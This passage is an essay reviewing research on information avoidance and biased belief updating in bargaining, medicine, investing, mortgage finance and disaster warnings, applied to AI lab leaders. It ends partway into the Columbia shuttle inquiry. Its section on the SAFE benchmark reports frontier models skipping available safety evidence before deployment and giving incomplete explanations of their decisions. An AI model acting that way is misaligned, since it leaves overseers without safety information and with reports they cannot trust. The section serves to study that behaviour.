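Babcock and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested motivated discounting among people who had all read the same material. Pairs of participants, one playing the plaintiff and the other the defendant, received a file from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each privately predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. The two then tried to settle while their legal costs grew.

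When participants learned their roles before reading the case file, plaintiffs predicted awards about $18,500 higher than defendants did, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading it, the difference was about $7,000 and 6% failed to settle. Roles were assigned at random, so differences in prior beliefs cannot explain the gap. Knowing their side while reading led people to interpret the evidence in its favour, and the bonus did not prevent this. People who evaluate their own employer's AI system almost always know their side before they see the evidence.

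It is much less certain whether people generally give good news more weight than bad. In *How Unrealistic Optimism Is Maintained in the Face of Reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked people to estimate their chances of dozens of misfortunes, such as a serious illness or a burglary. They then showed them the average chance for people like them and asked for a new estimate. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher. The researchers concluded that people take in good news more readily.

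Shah and colleagues (2016), in *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating*, argued that the method can produce this pattern even if nobody is biased. Suppose a healthy woman thinks that the average person has a 40% chance of developing heart disease and that her own chance is 25%, because her odds are half the average. She then learns that the average is really 30%. The method counts this as bad news because 30% is higher than her own estimate, but it is good news because the average is lower than she had thought. If her odds are still half the average, she should lower her own estimate to about 18%. The experimenter would then record that she ignored bad news, even though she updated her estimate correctly.

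The opposite error can happen to people who think they are at greater risk than average. But if more people think they are at lower risk, the errors do not cancel out, and rational people as a group will look optimistic. Shah and colleagues used simulations to demonstrate the problem. They then ran five experiments, analysed them in several ways and found no evidence of optimistic updating. Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied that the bias remained in their data after they accounted for people's earlier beliefs about the average risk.

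Eil and Rao's design avoids this problem because it measures people's beliefs about every possible rank and gives them evidence of known strength. But experiments with similar safeguards have also produced conflicting results. The economist Kozakiewicz calls the evidence inconclusive because some experiments show optimistic updating, some show pessimistic updating and others show no effect. In *Belief updating*, Barron looked for the asymmetry where people had only money at stake and found none on average. The evidence for a bias is somewhat stronger where people's pride is at stake, but it is still mixed.

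A general tendency to discount bad news is therefore not enough to show that a lab leader does so. The lawsuit experiment is a better guide because it compares people with opposite interests and doesn't require knowing what an unbiased person would believe. To apply its method to AI, researchers could give the same test results to people randomly assigned to argue for or against a launch.

### Whether avoidance spreads

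Bénabou's model of contagious denial had little direct evidence behind it until Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025) tested it in groups in *Heads in the Sand*. Participants knew that the session would end with either silence or a series of distressing screams. Each could find out which immediately, for free, or wait. If screams were coming, each person who chose to find out made them quieter for the whole group, so each refusal left them louder for everyone.

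The researchers told some groups that 80% of people in an earlier group had avoided the information and told others that 20% had. People given the 80% figure expected, on average, that 59% of their own group would avoid it, and 33% did. People given the 20% figure expected 37%, and 24% did.

Participants who expected more avoidance from others also said they would feel worse on learning that screams were coming, but no different on learning that none were. Bénabou's model predicts this difference. Participants might instead have been copying what seemed normal, but conformity would not obviously affect only their reaction to bad news.

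But the average combines people who react in opposite ways. About 40% of participants changed their decision depending on how many others avoided the information. Half of these became more likely to avoid it as more people did, and the other half became less likely. Another 42% always chose to know, and just under 9% never did. In simulations by Sonderegger and colleagues, the median share of avoiders was zero in a group made up entirely of people who avoid information when others do. The median rose to 22% when people who never look replaced 10% of the group, and to 100% when they replaced 20%.

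So a few determined avoiders could have a large effect in a company that hires or promotes people who go along with their colleagues. A company would be much safer with more people who look at the information whatever their colleagues do. However, the experiment had no managers, and in Bénabou's model denial spreads mainly from managers to workers.

### When an AI model decides whether to look

A company can also let an AI model decide whether to look at safety evidence. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a benchmark called SAFE. The model plays a professional who is about to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. It can inspect safety evidence first or deploy immediately. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150 and a cancelled launch earns nothing.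 The 900 scenarios vary the chance of a problem, its severity, the cost of inspecting and the form of the evidence.

When the scenario offered a named safety report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. Severity made a big difference. For example, o3 inspected the report 15% of the time when the possible problem was negligible and 89% when it was severe. Once the models had found a serious problem, they nearly always stopped the launch, so their main weakness was failing to inspect the report.

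Tafveez then used 50 scenarios to separate the cost of looking from the duty to fix whatever the model found. These are the shares of runs in which each model looked:

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Costs 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
| Free, with a duty that could delay or cancel the launch | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |

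Charging points for looking deterred all four models, while the duty deterred only o3 and, slightly, Sonnet. Most of the duty's effect came from the possibility that the launch would be cancelled. When Tafveez removed that possibility but kept the duty, o3 looked 86% of the time and Sonnet 96%. This is weak evidence for strategic ignorance in most of the models. With a 60-point charge for looking, adding the duty even made GPT-5.5 and Opus more likely to look, perhaps because it made the inspection seem like a normal part of the procedure.

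Declining to give up 60 points for an inspection may be sensible. If every problem would otherwise cause a failed launch, an inspection saves an average of 150 points times the chance of a problem, which is 15 points at 10% and 105 at 70%. A model trying only to maximize points should therefore refuse to spend 60 points at 10% and agree at 70%. Across the main benchmark, however, raising the chance from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points, although the models' explanations relied heavily on expected value.

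Those explanations were also incomplete. In a set of borderline cases, Tafveez replaced scattered background records with a report that the model could search for. This reversed 48% to 80% of decisions to skip, depending on the model, but the models mentioned the change in only 20% to 68% of their new explanations. None of their reasons for skipping counted as strategic ignorance, but the coding rules favoured classifying a reason as expected value whenever a model compared payoffs. The lack of a stated wish not to know is therefore not strong evidence that the models had no such tendency.

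These results matter if companies let AI agents decide which checks to run before releasing a product. An agent told to save time or computing power might skip a safety test that uses a lot of either, and its managers might never learn that the test was an option. The company would then be ignorant even though nobody there had chosen to be. Managers who did want to avoid bad news could get the same result by giving the agent a tight budget. Requiring the test, or giving it a separate budget, would remove the agent's reason to skip it.

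SAFE is a simple test because each scenario states that evidence is available and gives the costs and payoffs. An agent doing real work may have to notice for itself that it lacks information. Models might also behave differently when a scenario looks less like an evaluation.

### From students to executives

Experiments on students can show that a cause can change behaviour. Random assignment provides strong evidence that a direct question gets more people to look, and that having a side changes how people read a file. Some of these causes probably affect executives too, since running a company doesn't obviously protect a person from dread or self-interest. But there is no good reason to apply the 40% average avoidance rate to lab leaders, because rates among ordinary participants ranged from 16% to 73% across versions of one game.

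Larger stakes might change the results, but the evidence on this is limited. When Exley and Kessler multiplied the payoffs by ten, from 60 cents to $6, 73% of online participants still avoided the information. A decision about a new AI system can be worth billions, however, and an executive would surely think about it for longer than an online worker thinks about a decision worth 60 cents. An executive also has advisers, who can draw attention to a warning or keep it off the agenda.

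The moral games also differ from AI development because their participants gain at someone else's expense, while a lab leader could die in the catastrophe too. The experiment with the screams is closer because everyone in the group faces the same threat, but its participants had no careers or investors to protect, and their decision was over within an hour. Lab leaders make related decisions for years and have time to build habits, or whole organisations, that keep unwelcome information away from them.

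Executives may also be less prone to dread than the average student, or better at not thinking about the risk, because people who found it unbearable may have left the industry or never joined. Researchers have run some experiments on politicians and policy staff, who at least have experience making decisions for other people. For company leaders, most of the evidence has to come from how they handled particular warnings.

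## Behaviour of patients, investors and finance professionals

Patients and investors decide whether to look at information about their own health and money, and a mistake can harm them far more than it would in an experiment. Researchers have also studied managers who traded mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. These managers are a closer parallel to AI lab staff, because they worked in the industry that was heading for disaster.

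### Patients who would rather not know

Nearly one person in three avoids medical information or is likely to, as Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025) found in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*. They combined 92 studies and six survey datasets, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. They counted people who refused a test, stayed away from doctors or never returned for a result, as well as people who expected to avoid information. The rate varied by disease:

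| Disease | Share avoiding information | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alzheimer's disease | 41% | 2% to 81% |
| Huntington's disease | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| HIV | 32% | 25% to 39% |
| Cancer | 29% | 23% to 35% |
| Diabetes | 24% | 13% to 36% |

Alzheimer's and Huntington's are incurable, while most people with diabetes can manage it. People have more reason to find out whether they have a treatable disease because they can do more with the result and, as in Kőszegi's model, a bad result is less frightening. But Offer and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and the confidence intervals overlap. The Alzheimer's figure comes from only three studies. The diseases also differ in other ways, such as how much stigma they carry.

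The differences are larger for genetic tests. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) cites studies of people with a family history of disease. About 60% took a test for genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer, and about 40% took one for colon cancer. Only 25% were interested in a test for Alzheimer's, and fewer than 10% of people at risk of Huntington's take the test for it.

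That last figure means over 90% go untested, far more than the 40% in the table. One likely reason for the gap is that some surveys ask people what they would do, and more people say they would take a test than actually take one. Lab leaders who say they would want to see bad results may similarly overestimate their willingness to look.

Offer and colleagues also looked at which people avoid information, using correlations that run from −1 to 1. Avoidance was more common among people who expected stigma (0.36, from only three studies), felt overloaded with information (0.26) or were fatalistic about their health (0.20). It was less common among people who felt able to manage their health (−0.28) or trusted the medical system (−0.25). These relationships are modest, and even the strongest explains only about 13% of the variation in avoidance.

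Across 19 studies with 32,510 participants, how threatened people felt made no difference on average to whether they avoided information. Correlations in individual studies ranged from −0.42 to 0.28, so fear may lead some people to seek information and others to avoid it. If the same is true of lab leaders, convincing them that the danger is greater may not make them keener to investigate it.

This evidence passes only one of the four tests for distinguishing avoidance from other explanations, the test of whether people know the information exists, and it passes that only in part. Someone who never returns for a test result knows there is one, but someone who stays away from doctors may be worried about the bill. Stigma is a penalty for knowing, and some people might seek the information if the stigma disappeared. The figures do not show whether patients demand stronger proof of bad news,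 and patients have no competitors.

### Planning as if healthy

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and causes death about 20 years later. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a blood test can show for certain whether they have. Oster and colleagues used data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who knew they were at risk and had not taken the test. Over the next ten years, about 7% took it. The test cost $200 to $300 in laboratory charges, and perhaps twice that with consultations.

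Examiners regularly checked the participants for symptoms but did not tell them the results. Participants also estimated their own chance of carrying the gene. Those with few symptoms put it at about 40% on average. As symptoms raised the true probability towards 100%, the average estimate rose to only just over 50%. Even among people with unmistakable signs of the disease, 11% said there was no chance they had the gene.

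Untested people also planned their lives as if they were healthy. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they did not, and more likely to make major changes to their finances. Untested people should have fallen in between, but they behaved almost exactly like people who knew they did not have the gene. For most of these decisions, this was true even when their symptoms implied a risk above 90%. The test would therefore have been useful to them, although it could not lead to a cure.

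Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which untested people can believe whatever they like about their health, but must then act on that belief. (In Kőszegi's model, beliefs have to follow the evidence.) A test takes away the option of believing that one is healthy. For someone who would otherwise believe it, the value of testing is

p(Ω − δ) − C

where p is the probability of having the gene, Ω is the loss from making the wrong plans if ill, δ is the weight of hope and C is the cost of the test. Suppose Ω is 0.5, δ is 0.4 and C is 0.06. At a risk of 50%, testing brings a benefit of 0.05, which is less than it costs. At 70% the benefit is 0.07, so the person takes the test. If hope matters more than good planning, the person never does.

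This fits the finding that people were more likely to take the test as their symptoms got worse. In a separate dataset, 75% of untested people who had noticed symptoms later took a test to confirm the disease. A lab leader who behaved like this would order a safety test only once incidents had made the danger fairly obvious.

*Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* offers another possible explanation, that the disease itself makes people less aware of their condition. Oster and colleagues reply that people with very mild symptoms were also too optimistic, and that confusion would not always lower people's estimates of their risk. The first reply is stronger, because people who can't notice their symptoms would be optimistic without being confused.

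Everyone in the study knew their risk. People could keep the result private by paying for the test themselves, and many did, so fear of insurers probably does not explain most refusals. The participants barely responded to bad signs, which suggests motivated discounting, but showing this would require comparing that response with their response to equally strong good signs. The question about rivals does not apply here.

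### Small payments in Malawi

Some people who seem to be avoiding a result may just find it inconvenient to collect. *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status* (Thornton, 2008) reports a randomised trial in rural Malawi. Nurses offered people a free HIV test at home, and 91% accepted. The 2,812 people in the main sample then drew tokens for vouchers worth between nothing and three dollars. They could cash the vouchers when they collected their results two to four months later, from a tent an average of about two kilometres away.

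Without a voucher, 34% of participants collected their results. Offering a voucher of any value roughly doubled that share, and even the smallest, worth about a tenth of a day's wage, had a large effect. Someone terrified of the result would hardly change their mind for ten cents. Hope of treatment can't explain much either, since only about a third of participants expected treatment to become available within five years.

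Cost therefore put off many of the people who stayed away without a voucher, so they were not avoiding information in the strict sense. Thornton's figures imply that about a fifth of those with vouchers still did not come, and they are better candidates for real avoidance. Before concluding that managers at a lab dread a safety report, we should find out how much trouble it is to get one.

Learning the result of an HIV test did not change behaviour much. Two months later, sexually active HIV-positive people who had learned their result were three times as likely to buy condoms as those who had not, but on average they bought only two more. Learning of a negative result had no effect.

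The trial clearly meets the criterion that people knew the information existed, since each of them had given a sample. They faced no legal or competitive penalty for collecting the result, though neighbours might have seen them at the tent. Thornton did not examine how people judge good and bad news, and the trial did not involve rivalry.

### Investors who look away

Investors can check their savings online in seconds, for free, and the website records when they do. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, used these records to study whether people check less often when they expect bad news. They argued that looking at a gain or loss makes it feel bigger, so investors who hear that the market is up have more reason to look. In both datasets, one Scandinavian and one American, investors checked more often when markets were rising than when they were flat or falling.

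In *Financial Attention* (2015), Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues used daily records for 1,168,309 retirement accounts from 2007 and 2008. They analysed a random 100,000 whose owners received no statements by post. After a day when the US stock market fell, 9.5% fewer people logged in. Falls over the previous week or month also reduced logins. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for front-page coverage of the market, so a shortage of news does not explain it.

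More people logged in on both Saturday and Sunday after the market had done well. The second look had little practical use, even for people who wanted to trade, because markets are closed at weekends and prices do not change between the two days. People seem to have enjoyed seeing the good news again.

Among investors with a statistically clear pattern, 79% checked their accounts less after the market fell and 21% checked them more. The avoidance was stronger among investors with larger balances, who had more at stake. Among investors who held no shares, about two thirds of those with a clear pattern checked more after a fall, perhaps because they were pleased to have missed it.

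The effect also disappeared when the news was bad enough. After a one-day fall of more than about 3%, more people logged in than after a day with no change, and many checked their accounts during the crisis of late 2008. A leader with the same habits might ignore several small warnings and then pay close attention after a disaster.

Looking away may be sensible for some investors. In falling markets, people who checked their investments less also traded less, which may have stopped them from selling in a panic. Looking away is harder to defend when someone needs to act. *The Ostrich in Us*, a study of bank customers, reports that people pay less attention to their accounts once the balance turns negative, and even less as their overdraft grows. Many of them could probably have limited the damage by spending less.

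The login studies give the clearest evidence that people knew the information existed and avoided it without any legal or competitive reason. But they measure how often people look, not how they weigh what they see, and they can't be used to answer the question about rivals. Sicherman and colleagues expect professional fund managers to behave differently from ordinary savers.

### What mortgage professionals did with their own homes

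Before the 2008 crisis, banks and other firms bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, a practice called securitisation. House prices in 20 large US metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many people later assumed that Wall Street had seen the crash coming and kept selling for the bonuses, but the people in this business may instead have believed that house prices would hold up. They would have behaved much the same at work in either case.

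In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) distinguished between these explanations by studying the managers' decisions about their own homes. A manager who expected a crash might still sell mortgage securities to earn a bonus, but would have no such incentive to buy a bigger house.

The researchers selected 400 managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors, below top executives. Public property records showed which homes the managers bought and sold from 2000 to 2010. The researchers compared them with 400 financial analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders, and with 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but had less reason to know about housing.

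If the managers had known that a crash was coming, Cheng and colleagues expected to see at least one of four signs:

1. They would sell homes or move to cheaper ones in 2004–2006.
2. They would avoid buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones.
3. Their housing deals would turn out better than other people's.
4. They would buy cheaper homes relative to their income, because they would expect their large bonuses to end.

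They found none of these. In 2005, the managers bought 12 second homes or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for already owning several homes, the gap with the analysts was statistically significant, but the gap with the lawyers was not. The managers were also no quicker to sell before the crash. Relative to keeping the homes each group owned in 2000, the managers' trades performed 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts' trades. The homes the managers bought during the boom were no cheaper relative to their income.

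Managers who sold mortgage securities did 6 percentage points worse on their own housing deals than managers who bought the securities, even though the sellers should have known the most about what was in them. Managers at the firms whose shares fell most, including Lehman Brothers and Countrywide, also did worse than those at the firms that came through best. We would expect the opposite if the sellers had known about the risks and kept quiet. They may have come to believe what their jobs required, as people did in the lawsuit experiment, but optimists may also have been more likely to take those jobs.

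Cheng and colleagues considered several other explanations:

- **Bonuses:** The managers' average income rose by about $92,000 during the boom, compared with $58,000 for the analysts, so they had more to spend. But someone who expected a crash would probably have saved the money. In 2007 and 2008 the managers sold many of the homes they had recently bought, apparently because some had lost their jobs.
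- **Bets against housing:** Some managers may have protected themselves with investments that would gain if house prices fell. The researchers could not see those investments, but such bets were difficult and expensive to make.
- **Leaving the loss to the lender:** A buyer who expects a crash can borrow heavily and walk away if the price falls. The managers typically borrowed about 80% of the price, much like the other groups. They also did not favour states where lenders have little power to pursue borrowers.
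- **Enjoyment:** People may buy a second home for pleasure or status, whatever they think of the market. But the managers' second homes were more often flats than the analysts' were, which suggests that they meant to rent some of them out.

Honest error is harder to rule out, because Cheng and colleagues accept that someone who rationally considered all the available information might still have missed the bubble. In an early draft with the same title, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did. People who knew the market but did not depend on securitisation may therefore have seen some warning signs. That result was preliminary, and the published article leaves property lawyers out of the comparison group.

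The managers could also have known that loans to risky borrowers were bad without expecting house prices to fall in their own neighbourhoods. Some people in the business did have doubts, and described the securities as garbage in emails that came out in later lawsuits. A minority of the 400 managers may have known even if the average manager did not.

The study does not show that the managers avoided information, because it has no record of what each of them had seen. It can't rule out strategic ignorance, since a manager who avoided reading loan files for fear of liability would have known just as little when buying a house. It also does not compare how the managers judged good and bad news.

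The managers' personal finances offer evidence on whether competition with rivals explains their conduct. A manager who knew the danger and kept selling only because competitors would otherwise have taken the business had no such reason to take risks with their own money. On average, the managers took those risks anyway, which counts against that explanation. The method would be harder to use on AI leaders, because someone who expects human extinction has nowhere safe to put their money.

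### When nothing seems to help

Avoidance seems to be greatest where people think they can do nothing about bad news. Dread need not be the cause, because even a slight inconvenience is enough to put people off a result they cannot use. The Huntington's study suggests that inconvenience is not the whole explanation, because people refused a result that would have changed their plans. They may have felt that they could do nothing, when in fact they could have done quite a lot. The overdrawn bank customers are an exception to the pattern, unless they felt helpless too.

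The pattern would carry over to AI only if leaders felt similarly powerless. The head of a lab can delay a release or pay for more safety work, but may still feel powerless if they expect rivals to carry on regardless. If so, leaders should become more interested in evidence of danger once there is a credible way to slow every lab at once, even if nobody has used it yet.

The leader would also need to be able to refuse the information. A patient can decline a test, but a lab's engineers may run one and report the result whether or not the chief executive wants it. A leader may not need to avoid an ambiguous report that is easy to explain away, whereas a Huntington's test gives a clear answer.

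These conditions are more likely to hold for some AI risks than for others. Leaders can do something about flaws that engineers can fix within a week. They have more reason to avoid asking whether anyone could control a system far more capable than its makers, because a lab might have no remedy if the answer were no. Running many tests for fixable flaws is therefore poor evidence that a lab's leaders are willing to face the worst news.

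## How people respond to disaster warnings

Patients and investors can often avoid bad news by not looking. A hurricane warning reaches most people in the storm's path whether they want it or not, so disaster researchers have mostly studied whether people believe warnings and what they do next. Popular writers often blame slow responses on normalcy bias. If nearly everyone had this bias, AI leaders would probably have it too, but the evidence that it is so common is poor.

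### Where the 80% figure comes from

In 1986 the sociologist Thomas Drabek summarised decades of disaster research and reported that people first react to a warning with disbelief. In 1994 Omer and Alon described normalcy bias as underestimating either the probability of a disaster or the disruption it would cause.

The claim that about 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster is often repeated online. The usual citation is a popular science article, io9's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, but it gives a figure of about 70%. The article lists four publications at the end but does not attribute the figure to any of them.

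One of the four is a magazine feature, Ripley's *How to Get Out Alive* (2005), which contains no figure for normalcy bias but divides people in disasters into three groups. About 10% to 15% stay calm and act quickly, another 15% or less become hysterical, and the vast majority do very little. Subtracting the two small groups leaves roughly 70% to 80%, which may be where both numbers came from.

Ripley took the description of the majority as "stunned and bewildered" from *Why people 'freeze' in an emergency* (Leach, 2004). Leach analysed witness statements, survivor debriefings and official reports from shipwrecks and aircraft emergencies to explain why people freeze in the first moments of an accident. But a passenger who freezes in a burning plane may believe it is on fire. These sources therefore do not support the claim that 80% of people disbelieve or play down warnings, and they are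 even weaker evidence about executives who have had years to think.

To measure normalcy bias properly, researchers would need to know how worried an unbiased person would be. The disaster researcher Michael Lindell told Ripley that most people never experience a disaster, so the most reasonable first reaction is to think that this can't be one.

### From warning to action

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) gives the main account of how people respond to warnings. In this account, the response starts with a sign of danger, such as a funnel cloud, neighbours packing their cars or an official message. People have to receive the warning, notice it and understand it. When a tornado approached Saragosa, Texas, for example, warnings on an English-language radio station did not reach residents who listened to Spanish-language stations.

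People then form views about the threat, the actions open to them and the other parties involved, including whom they trust and whose job it is to protect them. Their decision depends on five questions:

1. Is the threat real?
2. Could it harm me badly enough that I need to act?
3. What could I do?
4. Which option is best, compared with carrying on as normal?
5. Do I need to do it now?

People who cannot answer one of these questions look for more information, often from a different source, and then return to the question. They can therefore seek confirmation at any stage, but very commonly do so soon after a sudden warning. Some skip stages, especially when a highly trusted authority tells them to leave.

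Disaster researchers use the term "milling" for checking a warning with other sources before acting on it. Drabek found in 2001 that most people told to leave before a hurricane or flood consulted at least four sources first. io9 suggests that they keep asking because they want someone to tell them that everything is fine. Lindell and Perry, however, conclude that bad responses to disasters result more often from inadequate information than from faulty thinking. They also conclude that confirming a warning delays action but can make people more likely to follow the advice.

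Checking a warning before acting on it can be sensible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning is right one time in ten, leaving home does a family 10 units of harm, and being at home when the storm hits does 80. Ignoring the warning then does 8 units of harm on average, slightly less than leaving at once. If the family can find out for certain whether the storm will hit, they need to leave only one time in ten. Even if leaving late adds 20 units of harm, checking first does only 3 on average. But if the warning is right half the time, checking first does 15 on average, and the family should leave at once.

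Delay alone is therefore not evidence of bias. A better sign is that someone accepts the first reassuring answer but keeps questioning alarming ones, since motivated discounting involves demanding more proof for unwelcome conclusions. When a warning is ambiguous, even unbiased people can keep checking until they no longer have time to escape.

Believing in a threat may also not be enough to make people act. *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* reports four telephone surveys, each of 400 people, in a community exposed to possible chemical leaks. Residents' views of the recommended action and of what others expected of them predicted whether they intended to shelter indoors, but their views of the threat did not. Lindell and Perry also cite research that attributed poor earthquake preparation to people's belief that the federal government was mainly responsible for dealing with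 earthquakes.

### Right about the storm, wrong about the damage

Researchers telephoned coastal residents as hurricanes approached to see where these judgements go wrong. Robert Meyer and colleagues (2014) reported the results for Isaac and Sandy, both in 2012. Milch, Broad and colleagues (2018), in *Decision Science Perspectives on Hurricane Vulnerability*, combined them with surveys from Earl in 2010 and Irene in 2011, for 2,331 respondents in total. Asking people before the storm avoids relying on their later memory of what they expected. But at most 10% of calls led to a completed survey, and most respondents owned their homes, so the percentages may not hold for all coastal residents.

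Residents in the path of Hurricanes Isaac and Sandy gave estimates of the chance of hurricane-force winds that were, on average, about five times as high as the scientific ones. Yet only 13% of those threatened by Isaac and 17% of those threatened by Sandy thought they would suffer any personal harm. In *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks*, Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan found that people living on New York City's floodplain similarly overestimated the probability of a flood but underestimated the damage.

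Errors about damage can easily outweigh errors about probability. Suppose a house has a 10% chance of flood damage costing $100,000, an expected loss of $10,000. An owner who instead expects a 50% chance of wind damage costing $4,000 will prepare for a loss of only $2,000. Telling this owner that the storm is more likely would make little difference.

Many residents worried about the wrong kind of damage. Flooding was the main danger in all four storms, but 40% of those living within 500 feet of the water in Isaac's path thought wind was their main risk. Staying indoors makes sense in high winds but can be fatal in a flood. Meyer told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that most of the people Sandy killed in New York City drowned.

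*The Psychology of Misfortune* (2014), a presentation of the survey results, describes a resident who stayed home despite a mandatory evacuation order for Sandy. The owners had built the house after a storm in 1962. They had asked around and learned that homes raised on three cinder blocks had stayed dry, so they used four, and no water entered the house for 50 years. The morning after the order, the resident emailed a photograph of the flooded back yard, then sent nothing more that day or the next.

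According to the presentation, many people failed to prepare because they reasoned carefully from a wrong picture of the hazard. It rejects the explanation that people were unaware of the storm or underestimated its probability. Normalcy bias can still describe a resident who assumes the next storm will resemble earlier ones, but not one who thinks no storm is coming.

People also put off acting on what they believed. Before officials ordered evacuations for Sandy, almost 60% of residents in threatened areas said they would leave, but fewer than 40% left once the orders came. Milch and colleagues suggest that leaving seemed a good idea in the abstract, until people had to think about the practical difficulties. During both Irene and Isaac, the most common reason residents gave for not having put up storm shutters was that it was too soon.

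### Leaving the World Trade Center

On 11 September 2001, office workers in the World Trade Center had minutes to decide whether to leave. NIST, the US government's standards institute, modelled why some of them delayed. Ripley reports that the nearly 900 survivors interviewed for the study waited an average of six minutes before heading downstairs, and some waited half an hour. At least 70% spoke to other people before trying to leave.

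*The World Trade Center evacuation study* (Gershon, Magda and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 1,444 people who got out. According to Newsday's *What delayed people from leaving the Twin Towers*, about 40% of them delayed to gather belongings, 33% to look for a friend or colleague, 18% to make phone calls and 8% to shut down their computers. Some of these delays, such as shutting down a computer, look like treating an emergency as an ordinary day, but others, such as looking for a colleague, do not.

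Poor information also slowed people down. Only 20% of Gershon and colleagues' respondents had known what to do when an alarm sounded, and 26% thought they could escape from the roof. Many people in the second tower stayed because they had been told to, so they were following wrong instructions rather than ignoring a correct warning.

Despite the delays, an estimated 87% of the people in the towers got out in less than two hours. Most of those who died were above where the planes hit and had no way down. According to the NIST figures in Ripley's article, at least 135 people had access to open stairs and enough time to use them but did not escape, compared with about 15,410 who got out. Delay may have killed some of the 135, but researchers could interview only survivors, so little is known about how those who died responded.

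### False alarms before tornadoes

Many people assume that repeated false alarms make the public ignore warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested this with records of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After accounting for other differences, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in this ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. (A standard deviation measures how much areas typically differ from the average.)

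They also calculated that a fall in the national false-alarm ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. Issuing warnings more readily would not by itself save lives, because the harm from extra false alarms would roughly cancel the benefit of catching more tornadoes.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents did not know the actual ratio, and those who thought it was higher were more likely to take protective action. The survey relied on people's own reports, and people may say that they shelter when they don't. Simmons and Sutter used casualty records, which may reflect differences between areas that they did not fully account for. The casualty evidence is worth taking seriously, but the size of the effect of false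 alarms is uncertain.

Even a strong false-alarm effect would not necessarily be a bias. In 2008, about three quarters of US tornado warnings were false alarms. Someone who learns that local warnings are usually wrong has good reason to give the next one less weight, but perhaps not enough reason to skip sheltering in the basement, which takes little time or effort.

### What carries over to AI

A storm warning gives a place and a time, and within days everyone knows whether it was right. Forecasters can also compare it with thousands of earlier storms. Warnings of AI catastrophe usually have no date, and nobody can check them against a past case. That makes it much harder to show that someone who dismisses them has normalcy bias, because we don't know how worried an unbiased person would be.

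The tornado figures do not apply to warnings of AI catastrophe either, because a false-alarm ratio can only be calculated from warnings that have expired. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within a decade, spread evenly over the years. One quiet year should lower the remaining risk only to about 9%. People may still treat each quiet year as a false alarm, but we cannot estimate how many will from the tornado studies. The studies are more relevant to a lab's internal alarms, such as software that flags suspicious behaviour by a model. These alarms are frequent and staff can check them, so a lab could measure whether false alarms make people slower to investigate.

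Lindell and Perry's work on hazards without a deadline is more useful. An earthquake forecast may give no more detail than a 67% chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years. With no date to prepare for, people tend to watch passively until disaster strikes. This passivity does not depend on knowing the base rate, so it plausibly applies to AI leaders as well. A leader could sincerely believe that a catastrophe is possible and still never find a reason to stop on any particular day. The danger is also harder to confirm. Office workers in the towers eventually saw smoke or smelled jet fuel, but an AI leader may be able to consult only other people who are equally unsure.

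The distinction between believing a storm is coming and expecting it to harm you should also apply to AI risk, because it concerns how people combine two judgements. A lab leader who gives a 25% chance of disaster may have only a vague idea of what would happen or what the lab could do about it. Asking for a higher or lower percentage would not reveal this, so it would be more useful to ask what kind of failure the leader expects, who it would harm and what the lab would do at the first sign of it.

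The drop in evacuation plans before Sandy is a reason to be cautious about promises to pause AI development. Altman's statement that he would stand up to investors if he had to pause resembles an evacuation plan that a resident makes before any order is issued. The comparison is imperfect because a chief executive has staff and lawyers to help carry out a plan, but a pause would also cost far more than a few nights away from home.

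## Inquiries into organisations that had a warning

In a large organisation, the person who notices a danger often has no power to act on it, so the warning has to pass through several offices to reach someone who does. After a disaster, investigators can use emails, minutes and testimony to find out where the warning stopped, and sometimes whether a leader knew that specific information was available and declined it.

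### Pictures of Columbia's wing

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit its left wing. NASA engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. When the shuttle returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the hole the foam had made, and all seven astronauts died.

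The military could have photographed the wing while Columbia was in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes three separate requests for such pictures:

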